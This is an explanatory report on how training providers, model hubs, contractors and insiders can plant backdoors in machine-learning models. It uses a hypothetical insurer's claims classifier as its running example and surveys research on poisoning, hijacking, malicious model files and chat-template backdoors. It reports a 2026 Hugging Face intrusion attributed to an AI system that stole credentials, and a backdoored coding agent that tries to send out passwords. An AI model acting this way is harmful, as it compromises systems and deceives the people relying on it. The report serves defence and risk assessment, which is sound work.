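# Backdoor risks from model providers and other departments in cloud machine-learning training

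## Who handles a model in outsourced and shared training

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its weights, a large set of numbers, until its answers fit the training examples. Many organisations lack the data, hardware or skill to do this themselves, so they buy some or all of the work. Cloud companies sell model training, adaptation and hosting as machine learning as a service (MLaaS). Other firms build models to order, and public websites called model hubs offer finished models for download. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes MLaaS as increasingly common and notes that only a few laboratories train the large general-purpose models on which many others build. Even organisations that keep everything in-house tend to divide the work, with one department holding the data and another running the training.

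All these arrangements let someone other than its owner alter the model. That person could add a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden on ordinary inputs and appears when the input carries a particular feature, called the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a face-recognition system that identifies anyone wearing a certain pair of black-framed glasses as an administrator.

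### What counts as a backdoor

Write f for the model, x for an ordinary input, T(x) for the same input with the trigger added, and t for the label that the attacker wants. A backdoored model meets two conditions:

- f(x) = the right label for x
- f(T(x)) = t, whatever the right label for x was

*Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) states the condition on ordinary inputs slightly differently, requiring the backdoored model to give the same answer as a benign model would. This version is more useful because benign models also make mistakes, and a backdoored model can make the same ones without arousing suspicion. The condition on triggered inputs is also looser in practice. A trigger that works nine times in ten is enough for most purposes, and Li and colleagues describe "partial" backdoors that respond to the trigger only on inputs from one class.

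Backdoors differ from two better-known attacks, adversarial examples and conventional data poisoning. To make an adversarial example, an attacker finds a small change to an input that causes an unmodified model to err. The attacker doesn't need to take part in training, but usually has to compute a new change for each input. Conventional data poisoning corrupts training examples to make the model less accurate overall, which its owner will probably notice. An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose any trigger and reuse it on any number of inputs, without reducing the model's performance on ordinary inputs. Gao and colleagues conclude that an attacker can plant a backdoor at every stage of a model's production except testing, and that measuring accuracy on ordinary test examples cannot reveal it.

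As an example of how the terms apply, a hypothetical insurer wants a classifier that labels each incoming claim genuine or fraudulent. The insurer pays claims labeled genuine without further review, and an investigator examines the rest. The claims department labels past claims, a data team prepares them and runs the training, a contractor writes the training code, a cloud platform runs the job on its machines, and the digital department deploys the finished model on the insurer's own servers. Because claims include a written account of the accident, the classifier starts from a language model that the data team downloaded from a hub. An attacker would want the classifier to label fraudulent claims genuine, and the trigger could be as ordinary as the name of one garage next to a certain phrase.

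Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Poison in the Well*, define the usual measures of a backdoor. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered or added. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model handles correctly, and the attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it gives the attacker's label. Suppose the insurer trains on 50,000 past claims and somebody has tampered with 25 of them. The poisoning rate is 0.05 per cent, the maximum Feng and colleagues allowed attackers in their experiments. If the model then labels 1,880 of 2,000 ordinary test claims correctly, its clean accuracy is 94 per cent. A model trained on untampered data might have labelled 1,884 correctly, and nobody would investigate a gap of four claims. If the attacker adds the trigger to 200 fraudulent claims and the model labels 190 of them genuine,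 the attack success rate is 95 per cent.

The 95 per cent figure needs a baseline, because even a classifier without a backdoor misses some fraud. The 200 claims also have to be fraudulent, since the model would pass most genuine claims anyway. If the model passes 30 of the same 200 claims without the trigger, ordinary error accounts for 15 of the 95 percentage points and the trigger for the other 80.

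### What the customer hands over and gets back

In custom training, the customer gives the platform the data, the training code, the settings and often a container image, which is a packaged copy of the software the job needs. The platform runs the job and returns a file of weights with some logs. The customer can open the file, test it and train it further, but did not see the run. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) starts from the problem that a client who sends data to a server does not know which data the server used or whether it changed the training algorithm.

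According to the survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020), the platform can change the data and the training schedule while the job runs, but a customer who specified the architecture, the network structure that the weights fit into, would notice a different one. This protects only customers who specify an architecture and check the model they receive against it. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) assumes a user who receives both the architecture and the weights from the attacker. Anyone who orders a finished model without a detailed specification is in the same position.

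In managed fine-tuning, the customer adapts the provider's own model by uploading examples, typically pairs of a request and the desired answer, and choosing a few settings. The customer then receives an address for sending queries, but the weights often stay with the provider. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes how this arrangement could be abused. An employee of the provider could add backdoor examples to the training set and delete them after training, so a later inspection of the set would find nothing. The provider could also answer queries with a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for, such as the base model without the customer's fine-tuning. This substitution is ordinary fraud and need not involve a backdoor, but in both cases the customer cannot tell which weights produce the answers. As *Backdoor Learning* points out, a defender who can only send queries cannot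 modify the model, so the customer cannot repair it either.

A customer who downloads a model from a hub has to trust it, often knowing little about who trained it. The download contains a file of weights, usually with a description of the architecture and some code to load it. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes an attacker who takes an existing model, inserts a backdoor without access to the original training data, and uploads the result. The hub itself can also be malicious. *Atlas* (2025), a proposal for tracking where models come from, describes a hub that shows the customer a model with a different model's signature.

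A company that sells training can also outsource the work. *Handcrafted Backdoors* describes a case in which a firm sells training to its clients, sends the job to an honest cloud company, and edits the weights before passing them on. The model a reseller delivers can therefore contain a backdoor even if a reputable platform trained it cleanly.

### Two scenarios, divided by access

A malicious model provider and insecure cross-department collaboration differ in how much of the training process the attacker controls. Both names are working labels, not standard terms.

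A malicious model provider runs the training or supplies the starting model, so it can coordinate its choice of data, code and weights and check that the backdoor works before delivery. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside provider to train a loan classifier. The provider builds in a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details of the applicant's profile, and it could then sell that service to applicants. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), a customer who has outsourced the training can act only at test time, on the finished model.

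In insecure cross-department collaboration, an internal partner has legitimate access to part of the data, code or training process, and nobody checks what the partner does with it. For example, a claims handler's labels may go straight into the training set, or a contractor's changes may go live without review. These partners have less control than a provider. The claims handler cannot choose the training settings and may never find out whether the backdoor worked. Partial access can still be enough. Li and colleagues report a face recognition experiment by Chen and colleagues in which five poisoned samples in a training set of 600,000 images created a backdoor keyed to a single face. A trigger such as a pair of glasses required about 50 poisoned samples.

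The organisation has one advantage here that the customer of a malicious provider lacks. It owns every component and could inspect any of them.

*Handcrafted Backdoors* comes closest to this division in the literature. It lists an outsourced training service, a published pre-trained model and a company insider as separate settings for an attack. But its insider edits the weights directly, which requires more access than a claims handler or contractor would normally have.

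Opinions differ on how much to worry about attacks by providers. *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* (2022) calls the scenario unrealistic because companies rarely outsource training and a provider caught planting backdoors would ruin its reputation. The claim that outsourcing is rare no longer holds if the 2026 account of MLaaS is right. The reputation argument is stronger, but it applies only to attacks the company itself decides to carry out, and the attacker may be someone else. *Trusting What You Cannot See* considers a single malicious employee, and *Atlas* includes both insiders and outside intruders among the people who might subvert an MLaaS provider. Businesses do seem to take the risk seriously. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) cites interviews by Microsoft in which enterprises described backdoors as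 a major concern, though such interviews provide little evidence of how often anyone has carried out an attack.

*Contributor-Aware Defenses* also argues that privileged access to a training pipeline would be a catastrophic failure of operational security, and so is a poor starting assumption. Li and colleagues similarly describe in-house training as an automated process that only trusted administrators can reach. Security practitioners are less confident. IBM's *Becoming the trainer*, a study of attacks on training infrastructure, lists file shares and internal wikis among the common places to find credentials for a training environment. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* tells readers to assume that an attacker has compromised both the training data and its provider. MITRE, the American non-profit behind a widely used catalogue of attack patterns, warns that malicious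 code from an approved developer is extremely hard to detect because everyone takes that developer's internal controls for granted. It adds that the developer may have innocently left a way in for product support that someone else later found.

### Where a backdoor can enter

Gao and colleagues sort backdoor attacks into six "attack surfaces", according to the stage of production and what the attacker needs to control.

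- Code poisoning: the attacker alters software that other people use for training. Popular frameworks rest on third-party packages that are hard to audit. The attacker needs no sight of the data or the model, and Gao and colleagues think that this surface could affect the most victims.
- Outsourcing: the customer defines the architecture and supplies the data, and the provider that runs the training plants the backdoor.
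- Pretrained models: the attacker publishes a backdoored starting model, or takes a popular honest one, retrains it and redistributes it.
- Data collection: poisoned examples arrive from volunteers, web pages or suppliers. A victim who then trains honestly still ends up with a backdoored model.
- Collaborative learning: several parties train one model together, and one of them sends in manipulated contributions. *Backdoor attacks and defenses in feature-partitioned collaborative learning* (2020) studies a partner who holds only some of the facts about each person, and perhaps none of the labels, and who attacks through the updates that it sends to the others.
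- Post-deployment: the attacker changes a model that is already in use. Li and colleagues describe an attack by Costales and colleagues that overwrites weights in the memory of the running machine.

The insurer's project involves five of the six, all except collaborative learning. It would involve that too if, for example, the motor and home divisions kept their records separate and trained a joint model. The table shows the access each party has in its ordinary work. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the job saves partway through training, and the model registry is the store from which the digital department takes approved models.

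| Component | Who can read it | Who can change it | Route to a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Claims department, data team, cloud platform | Claims department, data team, cloud platform | Claims that carry the trigger enter the training set |
| Labels | Claims department, data team, cloud platform | Claims department, data team, cloud platform | Fraudulent claims with the trigger get the label "genuine" |
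| Training code | Contractor, data team, cloud platform | Contractor, data team, cloud platform | The code adds triggered examples while the job runs |
| Architecture | Contractor, data team, cloud platform, digital department | Contractor, data team; the platform too, if nobody compares the result with the specification | Part of the network's structure reacts to the trigger |
| Starting weights | Anyone, since the download is public | Publisher, hub, data team, cloud platform | The backdoor is there before the insurer's training begins |
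| Settings | Contractor, data team, cloud platform | Data team, cloud platform | The order or weighting of examples makes a few poisoned ones count for more |
| Container image | Contractor, data team, cloud platform | Contractor, cloud platform | An altered library changes the training while the visible code stays clean |
| Checkpoints | Data team, cloud platform | Data team, cloud platform | Training resumes from weights that somebody has edited |
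| Model registry | Data team, digital department | Data team, digital department | A backdoored file takes the place of the approved one |
| Serving configuration | Data team, digital department | Digital department | The live service loads another model, or alters claims on their way to it |

The cloud platform can change seven of the ten components, and also the architecture if nobody checks it. The data team can change eight. A purchasing review would probably focus on the platform because it involves a contract, but an employee on the data team can change about as much and has signed no comparable agreement. The claims department can change only two components, but they are the two that matter most for a poisoning attack, and its staff know better than anyone what a plausible claim looks like.

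The contractor cannot read the claims but may still be able to plant a backdoor. Li and colleagues describe work by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov in which malicious code makes its own triggered examples from whatever data the victim feeds into the job, so whoever wrote the code never sees the data.

Some rows fit the six surfaces poorly. The registry holds models that have finished training but are not yet in service, so a swap there belongs neither to outsourcing nor, strictly, to post-deployment. *Sentry* (2025), a system for authenticating model files, covers this stage better. In its threat model, internal or external attackers can tamper with a file in transit, at the hub, or in the user's own storage before it reaches the processor that will run it.

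### When two parties combine their access

The table covers each party separately, as permission reviews usually do, but some pairs are more dangerous than either member alone. The clearest example is a person who can influence training paired with a person who can submit inputs. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) calls this the colluding-user scenario. One party poisons the training data, and then the same person or an accomplice sends the finished model inputs that contain the trigger. At the insurer, these would be a claims handler and a claimant. The handler can mislabel a few dozen old claims but gains nothing from this unless the claimant, who can write anything in a claim form, includes the trigger. The trigger has no effect without the mislabeled claims.

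*MetaBackdoor* also considers a stronger attack in which the poisoner has no accomplice and no control over later inputs, so the trigger has to occur in ordinary use. If the insurer's trigger were simply the name of a garage, honest customers would set it off whenever they had a car repaired there, and the garage's owner could inflate the bills. Questioning the claimants would reveal nothing, since they would not know about the attack.

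In *SoK*, a systematisation of research on colluding attackers, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) examine such pairs more generally, asking whether one attack leaves behind something that another needs. Poisoning, for instance, can add rare and odd examples to a training set. Models tend to memorise rare examples, which makes those records easier for a later attacker to recognise. Someone who poisons the data can therefore help a second person, who has only query access, find out whether a particular individual's record was in the training set. They collected 28 papers on pairs that combine a training-time attacker with a later one, and 12 on pairs that attack only the finished model. They also tested five combinations that nobody had tried.

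One of these tests shows how shared access can help an attacker. The first attacker had access to the model's internals and used that access to reconstruct some of the training photographs, which were of celebrities. The second attacker wanted to learn whether one sex accounted for half of the training set or nine tenths. Working from separate data of the same general kind, the second attacker guessed right 63 per cent of the time. When reconstructions replaced three quarters of that data, the success rate rose to 88 per cent.

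That is a privacy attack, however, and the evidence on backdoors is thinner. Only one of the five tests involved poisoning. In that test, backdoored models were no easier to copy by querying them than clean ones, as the framework had predicted. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the best copies of the clean model reached about 86 per cent accuracy, and the best copies of the poisoned models reached between 76 and 79 per cent. But poisoning had also reduced the accuracy of the original models from 87 per cent to between 75 and 78, so the copies may have been worse only because the originals were. A drop that large would also reveal a real backdoor. The paper also reports the poisoning rates inconsistently, as 0.05 to 0.2 per cent in the text and 5 to 20 per cent in the table of results.

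None of the five tests involves two insiders building one backdoor together, so extending the reasoning to that case is an inference. Suppose the insurer's training code contains a filter that drops claims whose labels look wrong for their content. If a claims handler mislabeled 25 fraudulent claims, the filter would drop most of them. The contractor could loosen the filter and plausibly explain that it was discarding too much good data. A reviewer who saw only the labels would find what looked like a few clerical errors, well within the normal rate, and a reviewer who saw only the code would find what looked like a sensible adjustment. To suspect anything, someone would have to look at both changes together and know what the loosened filter had let through.

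Duddu and colleagues add that the more access an attacker has, the less they need a partner, which matters when an organisation assigns permissions. In their framework, an attacker with full view of a model has no use for an accomplice who can copy it. Narrow permissions at the insurer therefore do not rule out a backdoor, but they increase the number of people who have to agree to it. The claims handler and the contractor would need each other, while a member of the data team, who can change both the labels and the filter, would need neither of them.

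## The company that trains the model

A training provider can plant a backdoor without an accomplice because it can change both the labels and the code. It can also change several things that neither the insurer's claims handler nor its contractor has access to.

The cloud platform works on its own copy of the insurer's data. It could add 5,000 altered claims to the 50,000 it received, train the model on all 55,000 and then delete the additions. An audit of the insurer's copy would find nothing, because that copy would be unchanged. A dishonest claims handler, by contrast, can falsify only the claims he or she handles, and the false labels stay in the insurer's files, where an auditor can find them.

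The platform can also change the training objective, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The objective normally counts mistakes on the customer's examples, but an attacker could add a penalty of any size for labelling a triggered claim "fraudulent". The platform also controls settings such as the learning rate, which determines how far each batch of examples moves the weights. When the job ends, it can edit the weights by hand, or deliver or serve a different model from the one it trained. If the backdoor works badly, it can run the job again.

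### The BadNets experiments

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, introduced the idea that a company hired to train a model might plant a backdoor in it. Their customer sends the provider a training set and an architecture, and gets back the weights. The customer doesn't fully trust the provider, so it holds back a validation set D and accepts the model F only if

A(F, D) ≥ a*

Here A is the model's accuracy on D, and a* is the lowest accuracy the customer will accept. The customer might base a* on its knowledge of the task, the accuracy of a simpler model it trained in-house, or the service agreement. The provider never sees D, but may do anything during training as long as the weights fit the architecture and the model's accuracy on D is at least a*.

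An easy way to build a backdoor would be to add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first, but the customer's specification doesn't allow this. Gu and colleagues therefore tested whether they could train a network of the size the customer had ordered to both perform the customer's task and respond to the trigger.

Gu and colleagues started with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a network that classified them with 99.5 per cent accuracy. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in ordinary MNIST images. In one set of attacks, the trigger made the network classify one chosen digit as another. The researchers tried all 90 possible pairs with the single pixel. The error rate on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack success rate was never below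 99.9 per cent. They also trained a network to classify every triggered digit as the next one up. It did so more than 99 per cent of the time, and made slightly fewer mistakes on ordinary digits than a network trained without the backdoor. Some of these attacks worked only after the researchers had changed the training settings, which someone who only supplied data could not have done.

The second experiment used 8,612 images of American traffic signs in three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored models were supposed to classify a stop sign with a trigger on it as a speed limit sign.

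| Result, per cent | Honest model | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on ordinary signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Triggered stop signs read as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

Gu and colleagues conclude from the averages that all three models would pass a validation test, which is probably right if the customer looks only at the average. But the model with the bomb trigger lost 12 percentage points on ordinary speed-limit signs, and a customer who had set a separate a* for each class might well have rejected it. To set that threshold, the customer would have needed some idea of what a model without a backdoor could achieve on speed-limit signs, which is a good reason to train a simple model in-house for comparison. A provider who expected a test by class could keep training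 until the model passed that too.

The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

In a final experiment they retrained a backdoored model, first trained on American signs, on Swedish signs, as a customer who had downloaded it might. The new model scored 74.9 per cent on ordinary signs and 61.6 per cent on triggered ones, so part of the backdoor had survived. They then edited the American model's weights to amplify the neurons that responded to the trigger. At twenty times the original strength, accuracy on triggered Swedish signs fell to 45.1 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary signs also fell, to 68.3 per cent, compared with 72.7 per cent for a model without a backdoor retrained in the same way, which made the backdoor easier to notice.

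### What has changed since 2017

Attackers now need far fewer altered examples. Gu and colleagues thought it notable that the digit attack worked when triggered images made up only 10 per cent of the training set, whereas Feng and colleagues limited their attackers to 0.05 per cent. The reduction matters a great deal for a claims handler but hardly at all for a training provider, because nobody counts the examples the provider uses.

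Triggers have also become harder to see. *Impart* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a customer who uploads data, model and training schedule to an untrusted platform, using a trigger that differs from image to image and that people can't see. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the attack's average peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises as the altered image gets closer to the original, was 40.45 decibels, compared with 34.24 for earlier methods. Because the scale is logarithmic, this means the squared difference between the two images fell to roughly a quarter. An invisible trigger helps a provider mainly after training, when somebody might look at the inputs that reach the finished model. It adds little concealment during training, which the customer doesn't watch anyway.

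Zhao and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows nothing about the model's architecture or weights. A real platform would find the attack easier, because the customer has just uploaded the model to it. Like the customer in *BadNets*, theirs only measures accuracy on clean test data before putting the model into production. Better tests now exist, but *Impart* evaded the five defences that Zhao and colleagues tried, and cryptographers have since proved that a provider can build some backdoors that no feasible test of the model would find.

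The cloud services that Gu and colleagues listed in 2017 let customers upload a model and train it on rented machines. The largest change since then is that many customers now fine-tune a model they will never possess. *Trusting What You Cannot See*, citing a 2024 OpenAI announcement, reports that customers have fine-tuned hundreds of thousands of models through OpenAI's service alone.

### Getting the weights or only an address

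The checks a customer can make depend on whether they use custom training or managed fine-tuning. In the table, only the custom-training customer is assumed to receive the weights. Some managed services also release them, and customers of those services belong in the middle column.

| Check | Custom training | Managed fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Measure accuracy on held-back examples | Yes | Yes, by sending queries |
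| Compare the architecture with the specification | Yes | No |
| Examine the weights and internal activity | Yes | No |
| Train the model further to weaken a suspected backdoor | Yes | No |
| Confirm that the model in service is the one that passed the tests | Yes, if the customer hosts it | No |
| Repeat the training elsewhere and compare | Yes, for the price of a second run | Only if the base model is public |
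| Establish what happened during the original run | Only with evidence from the provider | Only with evidence from the provider |

Even the accuracy test is weaker in managed fine-tuning. In *BadNets* the provider never sees the validation set, but a customer who can test only by sending queries has to show the provider every test input. The provider could then recognise those inputs if the customer sent them again later. A careful customer would reserve some unused examples for each new round of tests.

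A provider that hosts the model also avoids the constraint that made the *BadNets* attack difficult, which was that the trigger detector had to fit into an architecture the customer chose. The provider can put ordinary software in front of a clean model to look for the trigger and change the answer when it appears. *Trusting What You Cannot See* lists altered and injected responses among the possible abuses by a provider, along with stored or templated answers to repeated questions, which save the cost of running the model. Examining the weights would not reveal any of these abuses, because the weights would be clean.

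These differences are a strong argument for the insurer's present arrangement, in which the platform returns a file and the digital department runs it on the insurer's own servers. The insurer still can't see what happened during training, but it can examine the file for as long as it likes and check that nobody has changed it since the tests. It would compute the file's hash, a short code that changes whenever the file does, on the day of the tests and later compare it with the hash of the file in service.

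### Planting a second task

A provider might also want to use the customer's model for its own work. In model hijacking, the provider trains the model to do a complete second task alongside the one the customer ordered. *CAMH* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an ordinary image classifier secretly trained to identify faces in pornography. The customer publishes the classifier as an online service, and the attacker sends it pictures like any other user. The customer pays for the computing and may be blamed for running an illegal service. The paper treats a backdoor as a special case of hijacking in which the second task is to give the attacker's label whenever the trigger appears.

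In one version of the attack, a malicious training company mixes its own data with the customer's and trains the model on both the customer's task and its own. It also trains a small extra layer, left out of the delivered model, that converts the model's scores for the customer's classes into predictions for the attacker's task. This layer lets the attacker's task have more classes than the customer's, which earlier methods did not allow because they worked by poisoning the training data.

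He and colleagues tested the method on standard image collections. The hijacked models kept about 98 per cent of a normally trained model's accuracy on the task the customer ordered, so they would pass most acceptance tests. On the second task, they usually reached more than 85 per cent of a normally trained model's accuracy. The hardest combinations, such as a digit reader that also had to recognise 43 kinds of traffic sign, exceeded 60 per cent.

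Hijacking a model is useful only if the attacker can query it after training. The insurer's classifier would be a poor target because it reads claim forms on a private server and sends back a payment decision. A company with a public image service is at greater risk. It could return only the chosen label, since the attacker's extra layer needs the scores. This would probably not stop every attack. When both tasks were reading digits, the smaller of two networks performed the second task without the extra layer at about 92 per cent of the accuracy of an honestly trained model. Checking logs may help more, because pictures for another task should look out of place among the service's normal traffic.

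### A dishonest company, employee or intruder

The right controls depend on whether the culprit is the company itself, one of its employees, or someone who has broken into its systems.

A company that plants a backdoor can also falsify its own records, so the customer needs evidence that the company can't forge, such as a repeat of the training by somebody else or hardware-signed proof of what ran. It helps if the company that trains the model doesn't also host it and choose the tests.

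A dishonest employee has to deceive the employer as well as the customer. The employee in *Trusting What You Cannot See* deletes the backdoor examples after training, so comparing the data before and after the job doesn't reveal them. If the insurer hashes its 50,000 claims before uploading them and asks the platform for a hash of the stored data after the job, the two hashes will match, even though the job read the backdoor examples. A count of the examples processed would expose 5,000 extra ones if the employee couldn't edit the log, but it wouldn't reveal that claims had been replaced. To detect both, the job would have to record a hash of the data as it read them and send the record to a store that the people running the job can't alter. Only the provider can set this up, and an honest provider has every reason to. The customer can ask, before signing, who can change a training set during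 a job and who would know.

An attacker may be an outsider with no grudge against the customer. Cloud platforms run files from thousands of customers on shared machines, and some of those files contain code. SC Media reported in April 2024 that researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, had uploaded an altered copy of a public language model to Hugging Face, a well-known model hub. They saved the model in pickle, a Python file format that can include code that runs when someone loads the file. When Hugging Face's servers loaded the model, Wiz's code ran and collected credentials from the shared cluster. Wiz concluded that it could have reached other customers' private models. In a separate Hugging Face service for hosting applications, Wiz found that it could overwrite any container image in a store that several customers shared. In a later summary of its research on several platforms,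 Wiz said that it could have backdoored popular models. Hugging Face worked with the researchers to fix the vulnerabilities.

Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes an attack on Replicate, another company that hosts and fine-tunes models, that worked without altering a model. The researchers uploaded a malicious container and used it to reach a queue that held requests and answers for many customers. They intercepted a request from a second account of their own and showed that they could change the model's answer. If the insurer's classifier had run on such a platform, an intruder could have changed "fraudulent" to "genuine" for any claim, without a trigger or poisoned data. Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024, and Replicate fixed it. Wiz says no customer data was compromised.

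Large cloud companies have had similar problems. *Pickle in the Middle*, by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a flaw in the software that customers used to upload models to Google's Vertex AI. The software stored uploads under a predictable default name and didn't check who owned the storage. An attacker with a Google Cloud account but no access to the victim's project could hijack the upload and poison the model. Google has also fixed this flaw. Customers who had picked an unpredictable storage name were presumably safe even before the fix.

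All of these were demonstrations by researchers, but in July 2026 Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion. The intruder again got in through a user-supplied file, a malicious dataset that ran code on a machine that processed it, and then stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters. The intruder was software, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed its own models' involvement on July 21. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models but does not state whether the intruder altered private ones. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that the company later found no unauthorised change in the software it had shipped, but warns that this doesn't prove the intruder lacked the access to make one.

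Customers can do little about how a platform isolates its customers from each other, beyond asking how it does so and whether it will run their jobs on dedicated machines. They can protect the files that pass between them and the platform by refusing formats that can contain executable code and by comparing the delivered file's hash with the one the training job reported.

### Would a provider do it?

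The usual reason for trusting a training company is that it has too much to lose. How much comfort this gives depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose that a provider would gain G from a backdoor and lose L if customers found out, and that it puts the probability of discovery at p. A provider that cares only about money will hold back as long as

G < p × L

If a cloud company has 10 billion euros of business at stake and the chance of being caught, p, is only one in a thousand, its expected loss is 10 million euros. That is more than it could plausibly make from fraudulent claims against one insurer. With the same p, a small firm with 2 million euros of business has an expected loss of 2,000 euros, and a single false claim might bring in more. These figures are invented, but the pattern should hold generally. The risk to its reputation deters a large provider even when detection is unlikely,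 but gives much less assurance about a small provider or a reseller that could close and reopen under another name. It does little to deter a dishonest employee and nothing to deter an intruder.

Backdoors are hard to detect, so the chance of being caught (p) is small, though perhaps not as small as the research suggests. Researchers ask whether a customer could find a backdoor by examining the model, but using the backdoor can also expose the attackers. A backdoor in the insurer's classifier earns nothing until somebody submits a false claim containing the trigger, and each such claim stays on file with a name and a bank account attached. The more often the attackers use the backdoor, the more evidence they leave and the more accomplices they have who might talk.

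Contracts add damages to L only if the customer can prove its case. A classifier that passes a false claim may have made an ordinary mistake. Even if the insurer could show that the model contained a backdoor, the platform could point out that the starting weights came from a public hub and the code from a contractor. Honest companies also suffer from the lack of proof, since *Trusting What You Cannot See* observes that providers cannot prove they did the training as agreed. A clause requiring the provider to keep records of the job and hand them over on request is therefore likely to be worth more than a promise not to tamper with the model.

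A company that wants to cheat its customers has easier ways than planting a backdoor. *Trusting What You Cannot See* gives the example of a customer who pays for three passes over 100,000 examples and gets one pass over 50,000, which is a sixth of the work. The provider could also start from a cheaper base model than the one in the contract. Either fraud makes money on every job, needs no accomplice, and leaves a model that looks only slightly worse than expected. A dishonest company is therefore much more likely to cheat in these ways than to plant a backdoor. Good evidence of how the training ran would expose both kinds of cheating.

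*BadNets*, *Impart*, *CAMH* and *Trusting What You Cannot See* all describe hypothetical malicious providers, and none reports a confirmed case of a commercial training provider planting a backdoor in a customer's model. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since a model with a successful backdoor would look ordinary and have an ordinary error rate. Break-ins at model platforms have been documented. Anyone approving a contract with a large, established provider should probably worry about intruders first, employees second and the company's own intentions last. A small or unknown provider deserves as much suspicion as anyone who might break into it.

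## Suppliers of ready-made models and training code

A supplier can plant a backdoor without seeing the customer's data or taking part in the training. The insurer has two suppliers of this kind: the publisher of the language model that the data team downloaded, and the contractor who writes the training code. Neither can read the claims, but the insurer trains the publisher's model with the contractor's code. A supplier can hide something in four places:

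- Weights: some of the numbers in a ready-made model can respond to a trigger.
- Architecture: the network's structure can include a part that looks for the trigger.
- Training code: the code can teach a model the backdoor while the customer trains it.
- Files and loading scripts: a model file, or a script that comes with it, can run malicious software on the customer's computer.

### Malicious software and backdoors

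Malicious software in a model file attacks a computer as soon as it opens the file. It needs no trigger and can leave the model's answers unchanged. The altered model that Wiz uploaded to Hugging Face worked this way. A backdoor, by contrast, is part of the model's behaviour and takes effect only when an input contains the trigger, so opening the file does no harm.

Safer file formats such as safetensors store only the weights and a short description of them, so opening the file runs no code. This stops malicious software but not a backdoor, because backdoored weights are numbers like any others and the file stores them unchanged. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that scanners for malicious code in model files have the same limitation.

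The distinction between malicious software and a backdoored model matters less when the model can run commands. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied agents that repair software by editing and running code. When their backdoored agent read a file containing a certain comment, it tried to send a file of passwords to the attacker. This would do the same damage as malicious software, yet a scan of the model file would find nothing. The insurer's classifier can only label claims, so a backdoor in it could cost money but not steal passwords.

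A model restricted to a few permitted answers can still contain a backdoor. In *Hidden Risks of Jev*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one in a small model of this kind by corrupting 5 per cent of its training records.

### Loading scripts

A customer who accepts only safetensors files may still run a stranger's code. Standard libraries contain the code for common architectures, but a model with an unusual architecture needs its own, which the publisher supplies as Python files alongside the weights. Hugging Face's library runs these files only if the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code. The files then have all the permissions of the user's program.

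Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, counted how many model repositories on five platforms include such code.

| Platform | Repositories with custom code | All repositories | Share, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 2,107,935 | 1.7 |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 192,556 | 3.2 |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 68,736 | 4.6 |
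| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100 |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100 |

In total, the hubs host about 46,000 repositories with custom code, though some are probably duplicates because OpenCSG copies models from other hubs. On Hugging Face, almost two thirds of the models with custom code generate text. Publishers there created fewer than 100 repositories with custom code a month in late 2022 and 4,898 in April 2025.

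The study doesn't establish how many of these repositories are malicious. Bandit, a program that checks Python code for security weaknesses, flagged 2,824 of the Hugging Face repositories, but 78 per cent of its findings concerned a minor programming habit. YARA, which searches for known signs of malware, flagged 2,562, but more than four fifths of its matches only identified a 3D graphics file format.

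Siddiq and colleagues ran several of the scanners that check uploads to Hugging Face on the repositories. The scanners found nothing in the code that runs during loading, because they mainly examine model files and not the scripts beside them. A customer can therefore infer little about a loading script from a clean scan. Hugging Face's verified badges confirm the publisher's identity, not that anyone has audited the model. As of October 2025, none of the five platforms fully isolated custom code while it ran.

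Many users misunderstand what they are agreeing to when they enable trust_remote_code. In more than 600 developer discussions, Siddiq and colleagues found people who believed the setting only let the library read descriptive information, and others who confused it with choosing a fixed version of the model.

Language models may also come with a chat template, a small program that puts the user's text into the format the model expects. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes how an attacker can alter the template so that it adds hidden instructions when a trigger appears. The attack requires no access to training and doesn't change the weights. Replacing the template removes the backdoor, which is much easier than removing one from the weights.

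### Why a backdoor can survive fine-tuning

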